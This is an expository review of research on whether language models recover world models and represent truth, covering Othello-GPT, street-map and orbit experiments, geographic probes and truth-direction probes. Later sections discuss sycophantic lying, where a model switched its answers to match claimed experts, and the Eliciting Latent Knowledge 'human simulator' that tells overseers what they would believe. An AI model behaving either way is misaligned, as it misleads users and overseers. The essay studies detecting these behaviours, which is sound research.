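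The probability of the next word is therefore a poor guide to how well the evidence supports a claim, although the model's answers aren't necessarily bad. If the software always picks the most likely word, the model will answer "held" after ten independent reports and be right 99.98 per cent of the time, much more often than any single reporter. It will give the same answer after ten copies of one report, but will then be wrong three times in ten.

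The example also gives Sutskever some support. With independent reporters, the best prediction gives the next report a probability of 0.3 + 0.4q of saying "held", where q is the probability that the dam held given the reports so far. This prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.58 after one "held" report, 0.64 after two and 0.70 after ten. To get these numbers right, a model must do something equivalent to weighing the evidence about the dam. But the reward for doing so soon becomes very small. Raising q from 0.99 to 0.9998 reduces the average loss by less than 0.0001. When all the reports are copies, the model only needs to recognise the copying, and estimating whether the dam held doesn't improve its next prediction.

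Real training text contains much more than the reports. If the dam broke, there will also be insurance claims, repair bills and photo captions about mud in people's kitchens, and a model that has inferred what happened can predict all of these better. Training therefore rewards a model much more for getting a fact right when the fact has many written consequences than when it appears only in a single, much-copied sentence.

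### What text cannot supply

A result in information theory, the *data processing inequality*, limits what a model can learn from any amount of text. If the world affects the text, and the model depends on the world only through the text, then

I(world; model) ≤ I(world; text)

Here I stands for *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Learning for certain whether the dam held would supply one bit. A single report that is right 70 per cent of the time supplies about 0.12 bits, and ten independent reports supply about 0.68 bits on average. Extra copies of the same report add no information. No training method can extract more information about the dam from the reports than they contain.

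Text also contains less than its writers knew. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) assumes that context affects both what a speaker means and which words she chooses, so she can leave out whatever the context makes clear. If she texts "It's still shut" to a friend who is waiting for bread, the friend knows she means the bakery, but someone who reads only the message doesn't.

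A model could know things that no person already knows. Finzi and colleagues argue that the inequality misleads people because classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. To such an observer, the rules of chess already contain everything about how to play it well. Real observers have to work it out. The program AlphaZero taught itself board games from their rules, without human examples, and became better than any human player. Similarly, a model might combine tide records from a hundred harbours and find a pattern that no harbourmaster had noticed.

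Computation can't replace missing evidence, though. A model could work out a new theorem from old axioms, but it can't deduce that the government moved the capital last month if its text contains no evidence of the move. Sutton similarly says that mathematics is largely a matter of computation, while the empirical world has to be learned. Once a model has another source of information, such as a camera or a program it can run, the inequality no longer applies to pretraining text alone.

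### When reports cannot show who is right

So far the example has assumed that reporters are right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose a model does not know this and has to work out their reliability from the reports. If about 70 per cent of a large number of independent reports say "held", one explanation is that the dam held and reporters are right 70 per cent of the time. Another is that the dam broke and they are right only 30 per cent of the time. For any series with k reports of "held" and m reports of "broke", both explanations give the same probability:

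0.7ᵏ × 0.3ᵐ

More reports of the same kind therefore cannot be evidence for one explanation over the other. Both explanations also give the same prediction for the next report, so neither gives a lower loss.

Adding more topics does not necessarily help. Suppose reporters of varying reliability report on many unrelated yes-or-no claims. If we reverse the truth of every claim and change each reporter's reliability from r to 1 − r, every report remains exactly as likely as before. A model can therefore learn from the reports which reporters tend to agree, but not which group is usually right. Adding a report that says "reporters are usually right" would not help, since it could be false too.

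The obvious solution is to assume that people are right more often than wrong about things they have observed, which rules out the explanation on which reporters are right only 30 per cent of the time. The assumption is sensible for dams, since people who were usually wrong about what was in front of them would not survive for long. But the reports don't contain this assumption, so a model or its developers must get it from another source.

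Logical connections between claims can also help. Suppose witnesses answer separate questions about whether a car was red, blue or green, and we know it was exactly one of these. Seventy per cent say yes to red, and 30 per cent say yes to each of the others. If witnesses are equally reliable on all three questions, they must be right 70 per cent of the time and the car must be red. The only other reliability that fits their answers is 30 per cent, but then the car would have to be both blue and green. This argument fails if witnesses could be reliable about one colour and not another.

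The most direct solution is to check some of the claims without relying on reports. If an engineer inspects a hundred dams and finds that reporters were right about seventy of them, we can reasonably trust similar reports about dams that nobody has inspected. A model may be able to check a claim about a computer program by running the program. It is much harder to say what would count as an independent check on a moral claim, and a debunker would not let us assume that people are usually right about moral claims.

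## What do models trained on games and maps show about world models?

Even if knowing the situation behind a text helps a model predict it, a given model may not have acquired that knowledge. To find out, researchers train models on small artificial worlds, such as board games and street grids, where they know the exact state at every step and can look for it inside the model. They are looking for a *world model*, an internal representation whose structure matches the situation behind the text and that the model uses to make predictions. They have to test for both because a representation could match the situation without affecting the predictions.

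### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A written game lists only the squares played, not the colours of the discs. Since a disc can change colour many times, a reader has to work through all the flips to know what the board looks like.

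Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model called Othello-GPT on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The researchers did not specify that the tokens stood for squares, that squares form a grid, or that discs have colours. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games in which a computer chose legal moves at random.

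On new games, the version trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01 per cent of the time. The championship version did so 5.17 per cent of the time, and an untrained network 93.29 per cent. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it, about a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent.

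They then looked for the board with *probes*, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations. Each probe classified a square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time in the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

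A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but the model might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations partway through the model's computation until the probe's output for one square changed, say from white to black, and repeated the adjustment at each later layer. If the model uses this information, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, it wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 when its unedited predictions were checked against the altered board. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 mistakes instead of 2.59. The model cannot have memorised the legal moves for those boards, because no training game reached them.

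The more powerful probes might still have computed part of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes are enough if they are trained on the right property. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for these categories was right 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for black and white. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc on the internal board just by adding a vector to the activations at each layer, after which the model made an average of 0.10 mistakes.

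### A board or a collection of local rules?

Later work found the same result in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Mistral. After training on 2,000 random games, the models had error rates of 34 to 77 per cent, but after the full set all were below 0.1 per cent. The models also learned similar board features, which Yuan and Søgaard matched across models with up to 99 per cent accuracy without being told which features corresponded. But when the models had to produce two moves in a row, 3 to 6 per cent of their predictions were illegal even after training on the full set.

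Some researchers think that these models rely on many local rules instead of a single coherent representation of the board. A 2024 analysis, cited by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, concluded that an Othello model's computations amounted to "bags of heuristics". Nanda and colleagues found some evidence for this view in the second half of the game, when the model often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. With few squares left, a simpler check may be enough, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's own discs. But editing the model's internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, so the model seems to use the board as well.

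Vafa and colleagues took a model that had learned to predict moves from a million games and trained it further to output the whole board. The model often got the board wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. They suggest that a model recovers only "enough of" the board to work out the next legal moves.

These findings are evidence against a world model if the term means a single compact procedure that follows the rules of the game. They are much weaker evidence if it means a representation that matches the board and guides predictions, because a collection of local rules could compute such a representation. The editing experiments are good evidence that Othello-GPT has a world model in this second sense.

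Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained models on two versions of Othello at once. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs flip, and in another, trapped discs disappear. The models' internal board was largely shared between games, since a probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other nearly as well as a probe trained on that other game. When the same moves would produce different boards under the two sets of rules, the middle layers represented which game was being played, and changing that representation switched the rules the model applied. Models may need something similar for ordinary text, where the same sentence can mean different things in a news story and a novel.

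### A street map with impossible streets

Legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, although it has no information about the board.

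They therefore designed two stricter tests and applied them to models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" and "NE". One model learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from 91 million random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal turn, and the first found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys.

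The *compression* test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The *distinction* test checks whether it allows different continuations after routes that end in different places. A model with a perfectly accurate map would score 1 on each. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 for compression and found only 20 per cent of the continuations that should have distinguished one place from another. The random-walk model was almost perfect on distinction but scored only 0.50 for compression.

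Vafa and colleagues also generated journeys with the random-walk model and drew the street map they implied, adding a false street only when the directions required one. The map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. It was much less accurate than a map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map". When they forced detours by replacing one turn in a hundred, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99 per cent to below 70.

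Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same random-walk model. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations, and could usually read which intersection a turn would lead to. They then edited the activations to place the taxi at another intersection next to its destination. The model chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases, and in none of them without the edit.

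Beckmann and colleagues argue that the bad routes arose because the model sometimes misrepresents the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their representations overlap. On long journeys, the signal for the correct intersection weakens and the signal for another can become stronger. The model then predicts a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. Test journeys typically covered a distance of 32 moves, whereas training journeys typically began only 9 moves from their destination. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

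The random-walk model therefore seems to have a good map but sometimes loses track of its position on it. It fails Vafa and colleagues' standard for having a world model, which is to produce all and only the valid routes, but it meets a standard that requires only an accurate map that guides its choices. The other two models do badly by either standard. The table gives their compression scores and the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could identify from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time.

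| Training routes | Compression score | Intersections identified |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 12.7% |
| Shortest routes, altered distances | 0.05 | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% |

Othello shows the same pattern. In Vafa and colleagues' tests, the model trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, while the one trained on championship games did badly. Random play and random driving reveal more of the underlying structure because they lead to many situations that a sensible player or driver would avoid. Human writing is more like the championship games, since people write about what interests them. This may partly explain Farrell and colleagues' observation that language models tend to be least accurate about rare situations.

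### Planets without gravity

In their 2025 work, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts orbits learns the physics behind them. They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a model to predict the next positions. On new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect.)

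They then trained the model further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predicted forces. They got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. When they applied the same method to a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions, it recovered Newton's law.

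Kepler predicted orbits from ellipses without a theory of gravity, so a model could fail in these ways and still represent orbits well. The failures count against a world model if the term means a representation of underlying quantities, such as mass and distance, that the model can apply to new problems. The test was also rather harsh. The force depends on a planet's own mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun, so representing it would barely have helped the model during training on positions.

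### Records and reports

The move lists in these experiments are *records*, which here means traces of events that don't depend on anyone's opinion of what happened. A *report*, by contrast, states what somebody believes happened. An Othello move list and the rules together determine the colour of every disc, and the computer that generated the random games recorded every move correctly. The taxi directions and planetary positions were accurate too, apart from rounding. These experiments therefore show that a model can recover a hidden state from accurate records. They don't show that it can learn the truth from unreliable testimony, which would require correcting witnesses' mistakes.

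Suppose spectators had written the move lists and got one move in twenty wrong. Many of these errors would be detectable, because the written move would be illegal or would make a later one illegal. A model that had learned the rules could often work out the actual move, which would help it predict later moves. Training on prediction would therefore reward the model for correcting the spectators' errors.

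But suppose every spectator always wrote C4 for C5 and C5 for C4. The lists would still be consistent with one another. The model would learn a board with two names swapped, and no later move would reveal the mistake.

In a similar experiment from MetaOthello, Chawla and colleagues trained a model on ordinary games and on games with the names of the squares scrambled. The model's internal representations of the two boards had almost the same structure. After a rotation to line them up, their similarity was 0.98, where 1 means identical and random representations reach about 0.68. A model can therefore learn how the squares are related whatever people call them, but it can't learn from the lists of moves alone that people have been using the wrong names. The same problem arose with the reporters in the previous section, whose statements would have been equally likely if every true claim were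 false and every false claim were true.

### Maps learned from human text

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied the Llama-2 models, which had learned from ordinary human writing. They fed the models nearly 40,000 place names and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. On names the probe had not seen, the R² for the largest model was 0.91. It was 0.86 for places in the United States but only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of them obscure. A similar probe predicted the year historical figures died with an R² of 0.84.

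They also found individual neurons whose activity varied with place or date. Fixing one of the date neurons at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book appeared.

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could produce a convincing map even if the model had none. The model might only represent which country a place is in, and the probe could learn the countries' coordinates during its own training. To check, they trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. The probes put its places in roughly the right direction from the rest of the world, but at the wrong coordinates. The largest model's error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. They considered this weak evidence that the model itself has a map.

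In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested the simpler explanation with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to appear near each other. The average of the vectors for the words in a place's name predicted its coordinates with an R² of about 0.5 to 0.6, compared with about 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 model. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places with the same name, reached 0.79.

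Most of Llama-2's remaining advantage came from putting places in the right country. Guessing that each place is at the average position of places in its country scores 0.96, better than any of the models. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted latitudes and the real ones was only 0.35, but this was higher than the 0.06 for one set of word vectors. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every method did worse on that continent than guessing the average position of its places.

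Other researchers have tested whether models use this information. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited the activations of two smaller language models. Edits that made a city's represented position more accurate helped the models predict its country, and edits that made it less accurate had the opposite effect. This shows that the information affects the models' predictions, but it would also do so if the models represented only countries. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues (2025) studied the positions of objects instead. They steered the model's answers in all 100 of their tests of the relation "above".

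Barenholtz's results weaken the case that Llama-2 has a detailed map, but not the case that its beliefs about places depend on geography. Even without a map, a model's beliefs can track geography through word associations. He found, for example, that the names of places farther east have word vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising". Such associations exist partly because of where places are and who settled or governed them. If a city had been on another continent, people would have written about it differently, and both the word vectors and the model would probably have placed it elsewhere.

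These studies go further than the game studies because they show that information about the world can pass through human writing into a model. But location is an unusually easy subject. The reports originate with surveyors who measured where cities are, and most writers who mention a city's location agree about it, so the model's training text contained few conflicting reports.

A text can also yield a good map of a place that does not exist. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (Louwerse and Benesh, 2012) found that how often cities appear together in Tolkien's novels predicts their positions on the map of Middle-earth. An accurate map inside a model can therefore show that the model's sources describe places consistently, but not that the places are real.

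Maps drawn from language can reproduce people's mistakes too. *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, published in *Psychological Science*, found that information from language accounts for specific distortions in students' judgements of where cities are. Many people think, for instance, that Rome is south of Philadelphia, although it is farther north. Researchers testing whether a model can correct its sources would learn more from places like these than from the thousands that most people place correctly.

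## Do models represent truth or agreement with their training text?

A model might accurately represent where Rome is and still have no general way of marking statements as true. Researchers have looked for such a marker since 2022, and many report a *truth direction*, a direction in a model's activation space along which true and false statements separate. This direction could mark statements that match the world, or only statements that agree with most of the training text. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart because most texts are right about the topics researchers usually test.

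### How researchers find a truth direction

The usual method starts with several hundred simple statements that people have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Researchers run each statement through the model and record the activations at the statement's last token, the only one that can carry information from the whole sentence. In a medium-sized model, these activations are a list of about 4,000 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions.

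The simplest probe compares the average positions of the two groups:

truth direction = mean activation of true statements − mean activation of false statements

It classifies a new statement by how far its activation lies along this direction. Another common probe, logistic regression, adjusts a list of weights w until the formula

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

fits the labels as well as possible, where h is the activation. Researchers often score probes by *AUROC*, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

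In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes, using statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, their probes were right between 69 and 97 per cent of the time, depending on the topic and layer.

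Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method without labels in 2022. It uses pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives these the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. The probe must therefore classify one member of each pair as true and the other as false, without labels showing which is which. Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80 per cent.

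Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that simple linear probes carry over from one topic to another, and even to negated statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether the wording of the statements could explain this. A classifier trained only on the words of plain and negated statements about cities scored 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, where Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99.

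The probes also don't create the direction themselves. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained four kinds of probe on a model with random weights, and they scored between 0.50 and 0.58. All four scored 1.0 on the same model after pretraining.

### What else a probe might find

Levinstein and Herrmann tested their probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes with more than 80 per cent accuracy on scientific facts had only 37 to 41 per cent accuracy on the negated versions. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to between 53 and 60 per cent.

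Later work traced much of this failure to the models and layers that researchers had chosen. Bao and colleagues tested probes trained on plain statements on negated ones across six topics. The probes did no better than chance on any topic in Llama-2-7B, but beat chance on all six in the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compared layers within one model. In the early layers, a probe trained on plain statements almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, as would happen if those layers represented the association between Paris and France but not the effect of the word "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

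Levinstein and Herrmann had a deeper objection, which better models don't remove. To train a probe, researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and these are mostly statements that nearly everyone accepts. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether a statement is "true and commonly believed", whether textbooks assert it, or whether scientists accept it. Where the labels are wrong, a probe for common belief would do better than a probe for truth. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which is familiar but arguably false.

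The method without labels has the same weakness. For any statement x and any property P, such as being widely believed,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

A probe for "true and widely believed" can satisfy the requirement that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to one just as well as a probe for truth. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, probes trained with this requirement were right 50 to 57 per cent of the time, and most had simply learned which sentence in each pair contained a negation.

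### Why predicting text could produce a truth direction

Training text doesn't label statements as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a model should develop a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page says the Moon landing was a hoax, the next sentence is more likely than usual to say the Earth is flat. A model that represents whether the text so far is true can therefore predict the rest better.

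One experiment tests this with a small artificial language. Each text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, for example "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Both attributes are correct in a fraction ρ of the texts and random in the rest.

Suppose a model has memorised the correct attribute of every subject and has to predict the last token. There are A possible attributes, and A is large. If the model ignores whether the first attribute was correct, it does best by giving the correct final attribute a probability of about ρ and spreading the remainder evenly. Its average loss is then

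−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/A)

If the model can tell which kind of text it is reading, its loss is zero on the true texts and ln A on the random ones, or (1 − ρ) ln A on average. Subtracting this from the first loss gives the *binary entropy* of ρ:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is the most a model can gain by working out whether the text is true. It is largest when half the texts are true, at about 0.69 nats (one bit), and falls to about 0.06 nats when 99 per cent are true.

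Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network on a language with 512 subjects, and it developed a truth direction even though 99 per cent of the texts were true. Within 1,000 batches, the network had memorised the correct attributes and was predicting them in both true and false texts. The truth direction appeared quite suddenly, after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the network began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability in texts that had started with a wrong attribute. When every text was true, so there was no difference in truth to infer, networks of this kind developed no truth direction.

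The mechanism is visible in a simplified version of the network, which combines the activations for the subject and the attribute. If the attribute is the one the network has memorised for that subject, parts of the two activations cancel out and leave a shorter vector. A normalisation step then scales every vector to the same length, which magnifies the prediction for the next attribute when the text is true. The network thus becomes more confident in what it has memorised after a pair that agrees with it.

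In this artificial language, "true" means only that an attribute is the most frequent one for its subject in the training data. If we replaced "Paris" with "Lyon" in every text that correctly names France's capital, the loss and the training would be the same, and the direction would mark "Lyon" as true. The experiment shows that a network can develop a truth direction without any connection to the world. It doesn't show that the truth directions in large models develop this way, and Ravfogel and colleagues say that the mechanism they found is probably not the only one.

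Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weak. They used news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. About 2.1 per cent of the events were marked as not having happened. The chance that two events from the same article were both marked this way was 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected if they were independent. But if an article correctly reports that a dam did not break, the breaking of the dam is marked as an event that did not happen, even though the report is true. The figures therefore show that denials cluster in news articles, not that false statements do.

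Llama-3-8B, a real model, provides better evidence. After two false sentences, it gave the correct ending of a third sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower than after true ones. Moving its activations along the truth direction tended to make the correct ending more likely, even after false sentences. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) found a related effect in four other models. Adding a passage to the prompt changed the truth direction, and the change was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training.

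### False statements and unfamiliar ones

A truth direction can't simply record how often a model has seen a statement. Hardly anyone has written that the Nepali city of Dharan is in Ecuador, and nobody had written that the city of Staakess is in Marbate before researchers invented both places. The count would be nearly the same for both sentences. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 16 models on thousands of such sentences about cities, medicines and word meanings.

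Probes with only two categories, true and false, often classified the invented cases as one or the other with high confidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained a probe with a third category, "neither", and it separated all three much better. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. Some of its success with invented cases may come from recognising strange names, but the result fits the mechanism in the small network, which compares a claim with what the model has stored. A model's stored belief about Dharan conflicts with the sentence about Ecuador, but it has stored nothing about Staakess.

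They also criticise the assumption that human labels show what a model holds true. A sentence about Bissau may be false, but a model that never saw the name in training has no belief about it. They define a statement as true for a model if what the model learned in training gives it enough support. This is a sensible way to study a model's beliefs, but it leaves open whether those beliefs match the world.

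### Fiction, ethics and flattery

If a truth direction marked a match with the world, it should not treat a novel like an atlas. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
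| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong |

Within each type, probes scored above 0.95, and a probe trained on any one type also worked well on the other four.

No real event makes it true that Frodo carried the Ring, so a direction shared by geography and Tolkien can't, on its own, mark a match with real events. It could mark what a well-informed person would say when asked. The setup makes this reading more plausible, because each statement appeared as the answer to "Please tell me a fact". However, it is true of Tolkien's books that Frodo carries the Ring, and people also use one notion of a correct answer for quiz questions about novels and rivers. The result therefore doesn't show that the model confuses fiction with reality. After Ying and colleagues removed the directions that several types share, they still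 found others that worked for one type and almost no other.

The ethical examples come from a dataset of short descriptions of everyday behaviour, and Ying and colleagues describe the good ones as "generally recognized as ethical". These labels follow general opinion, so the probe can't have learned to distinguish what is right from what most people think is right. The empirical statements have a similar limitation, because Ying and colleagues got them by asking another model for widely known and uncontroversial facts. Both sets therefore leave out the cases in which truth and opinion differ. The probe's transfer between the two sets is only weak support for the collapse argument, since the model might track more than agreement in either subject, or in neither.

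The probes failed on a different kind of test, detecting what Ying and colleagues call *sycophantic lying*. They asked the model science questions, then asked them again after a user had claimed to be an expert and given an answer. In 8.5 per cent of cases, the model changed its own answer to match the user's. Probes trained on the five types of truth scored only about 0.55 at detecting this. Probes trained on every type except ethics scored 0.74 on the base version of the same model and 0.62 after post-training. Post-training seems to have moved sycophantic answers further from the model's other falsehoods.

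Calling these answers lies assumes the model still believes its original answer. An expert's opinion is testimony, and a model might reasonably change its mind in response, especially since it adopted the expert's answer more often when it had been less confident. But probes trained on sycophantic answers could distinguish them from answers given when the user shared the model's original view, so the model must have retained some information about its original answer.

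A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, including the sycophantic answers. The model's activations therefore contain a general truth direction, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who gets good stock forecasts by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend on what the uncle says, but they aren't his beliefs, because he doesn't act on them.

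Ying and colleagues moved the activations of a smaller Llama model along different directions while it answered factual questions. Directions specific to one type of truth raised the probability of the right answer, relative to a wrong one, by about 5 per cent on average. The general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. A belief, as defined here, must guide the model's output, so the general direction is a poor candidate for where a model stores its beliefs. The specific directions are better candidates, though their effects were small.

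### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the underlying problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), before most of this research on probes. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, which its owners watch through a camera. The owners train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions about what the AI knows, and reward it for answers they can confirm.

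The reporter could learn to translate the AI's knowledge into plain language. It could also learn to be a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the camera would conclude and answers with that. Both earn the same reward whenever the owners judge correctly. But if a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, the translator will answer that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator will answer that it is safe.

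A probe that detects what most people believe is a human simulator in this sense. The risk is especially serious with language models, because predicting what people write requires a model to represent what they believe. Instructions can cause a similar confusion. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if a model followed its instructions in every example used to train a probe, the probe can't distinguish the true answer from the one the model was told to give, even if the activations still contain both.

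Models can be poor at separating what is true from what a person believes in conversation. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. If a user says "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia" and asks whether the user believes it, the right answer is yes. On false beliefs stated in the first person, the models were right only 54.4 per cent of the time. The published version of the study covered 13,000 questions and 24 models, all from 2025 or earlier. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, the newest of them were more than 90 per cent reliable at telling true statements from false ones but still had trouble with sentences that began "I believe that". The models failed to report what a person believed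 when it was false, which is nearly the opposite of a human simulator's mistake.

Role-play gives a more direct test of what a truth direction tracks. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. It compared falsehoods the person would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with falsehoods on the same topics the person would have rejected. The probe's scores were scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

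After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the model identified itself as the historical figure 98 per cent of the time. But the scores of falsehoods that the figure would have accepted rose by only 0.05 on the scale, to 0.43. Statements that the figure would have accepted and that are true now scored 0.86. When a user challenged one of the falsehoods, the model defended it only 14 per cent of the time. The role had some influence, since playing it lowered the scores of these falsehoods less than those of falsehoods the figure would have rejected.

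The truth direction therefore doesn't simply mark what the character would say, but it could still mark what a well-read person today would say, since modern writers agree that there is no aether.

### Separating truth from consensus

To tell whether a model represents truth or consensus, researchers need to test it on claims that most of its training text gets wrong. Studies often exclude such claims, sometimes for good reasons. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), for example, discards every question that the model normally answers incorrectly, because it tests whether probes can detect a model contradicting what it knows. But questions that both the model and most of its training text get wrong would show whether a probe tracks truth or consensus.

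Common myths are less useful than they seem for testing whether a model represents truth or agreement with its training text, because the correction may be more common in print than the myth. Many articles, for example, explain that people do *not* use only ten per cent of their brains. Researchers would have to count how often the myth and its correction appear, which they can only do for models whose training text is available.

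Testing a model on a myth that most texts repeat would not settle whether it represents truth or agreement with its training text. Suppose 70 per cent of writers repeat the myth and 30 per cent reject it, and those who reject it also make fewer mistakes on other topics. A model can learn which writers are careful, because they agree with the majority on most other topics while careless writers make scattered errors. A direction in the model's activations that marks what careful writers say would then classify the myth as false. This would be more accurate than following the majority, but the direction would still represent agreement with a group of people.

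A stricter test needs a claim that even the careful writers got wrong when evidence against it was already in print. The aether may be such a case. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it, but most physicists went on believing in it for years. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1900, fit a probe to claims that were undisputed then and remain so, and apply the probe to statements about the aether. If the probe classified them as false, the model would have gone beyond its sources. If the probe classified them as true, the model might be following consensus or might be too weak to draw the conclusion from the evidence. Giving the model only the experimental results and asking what follows from them would help to separate these explanations.

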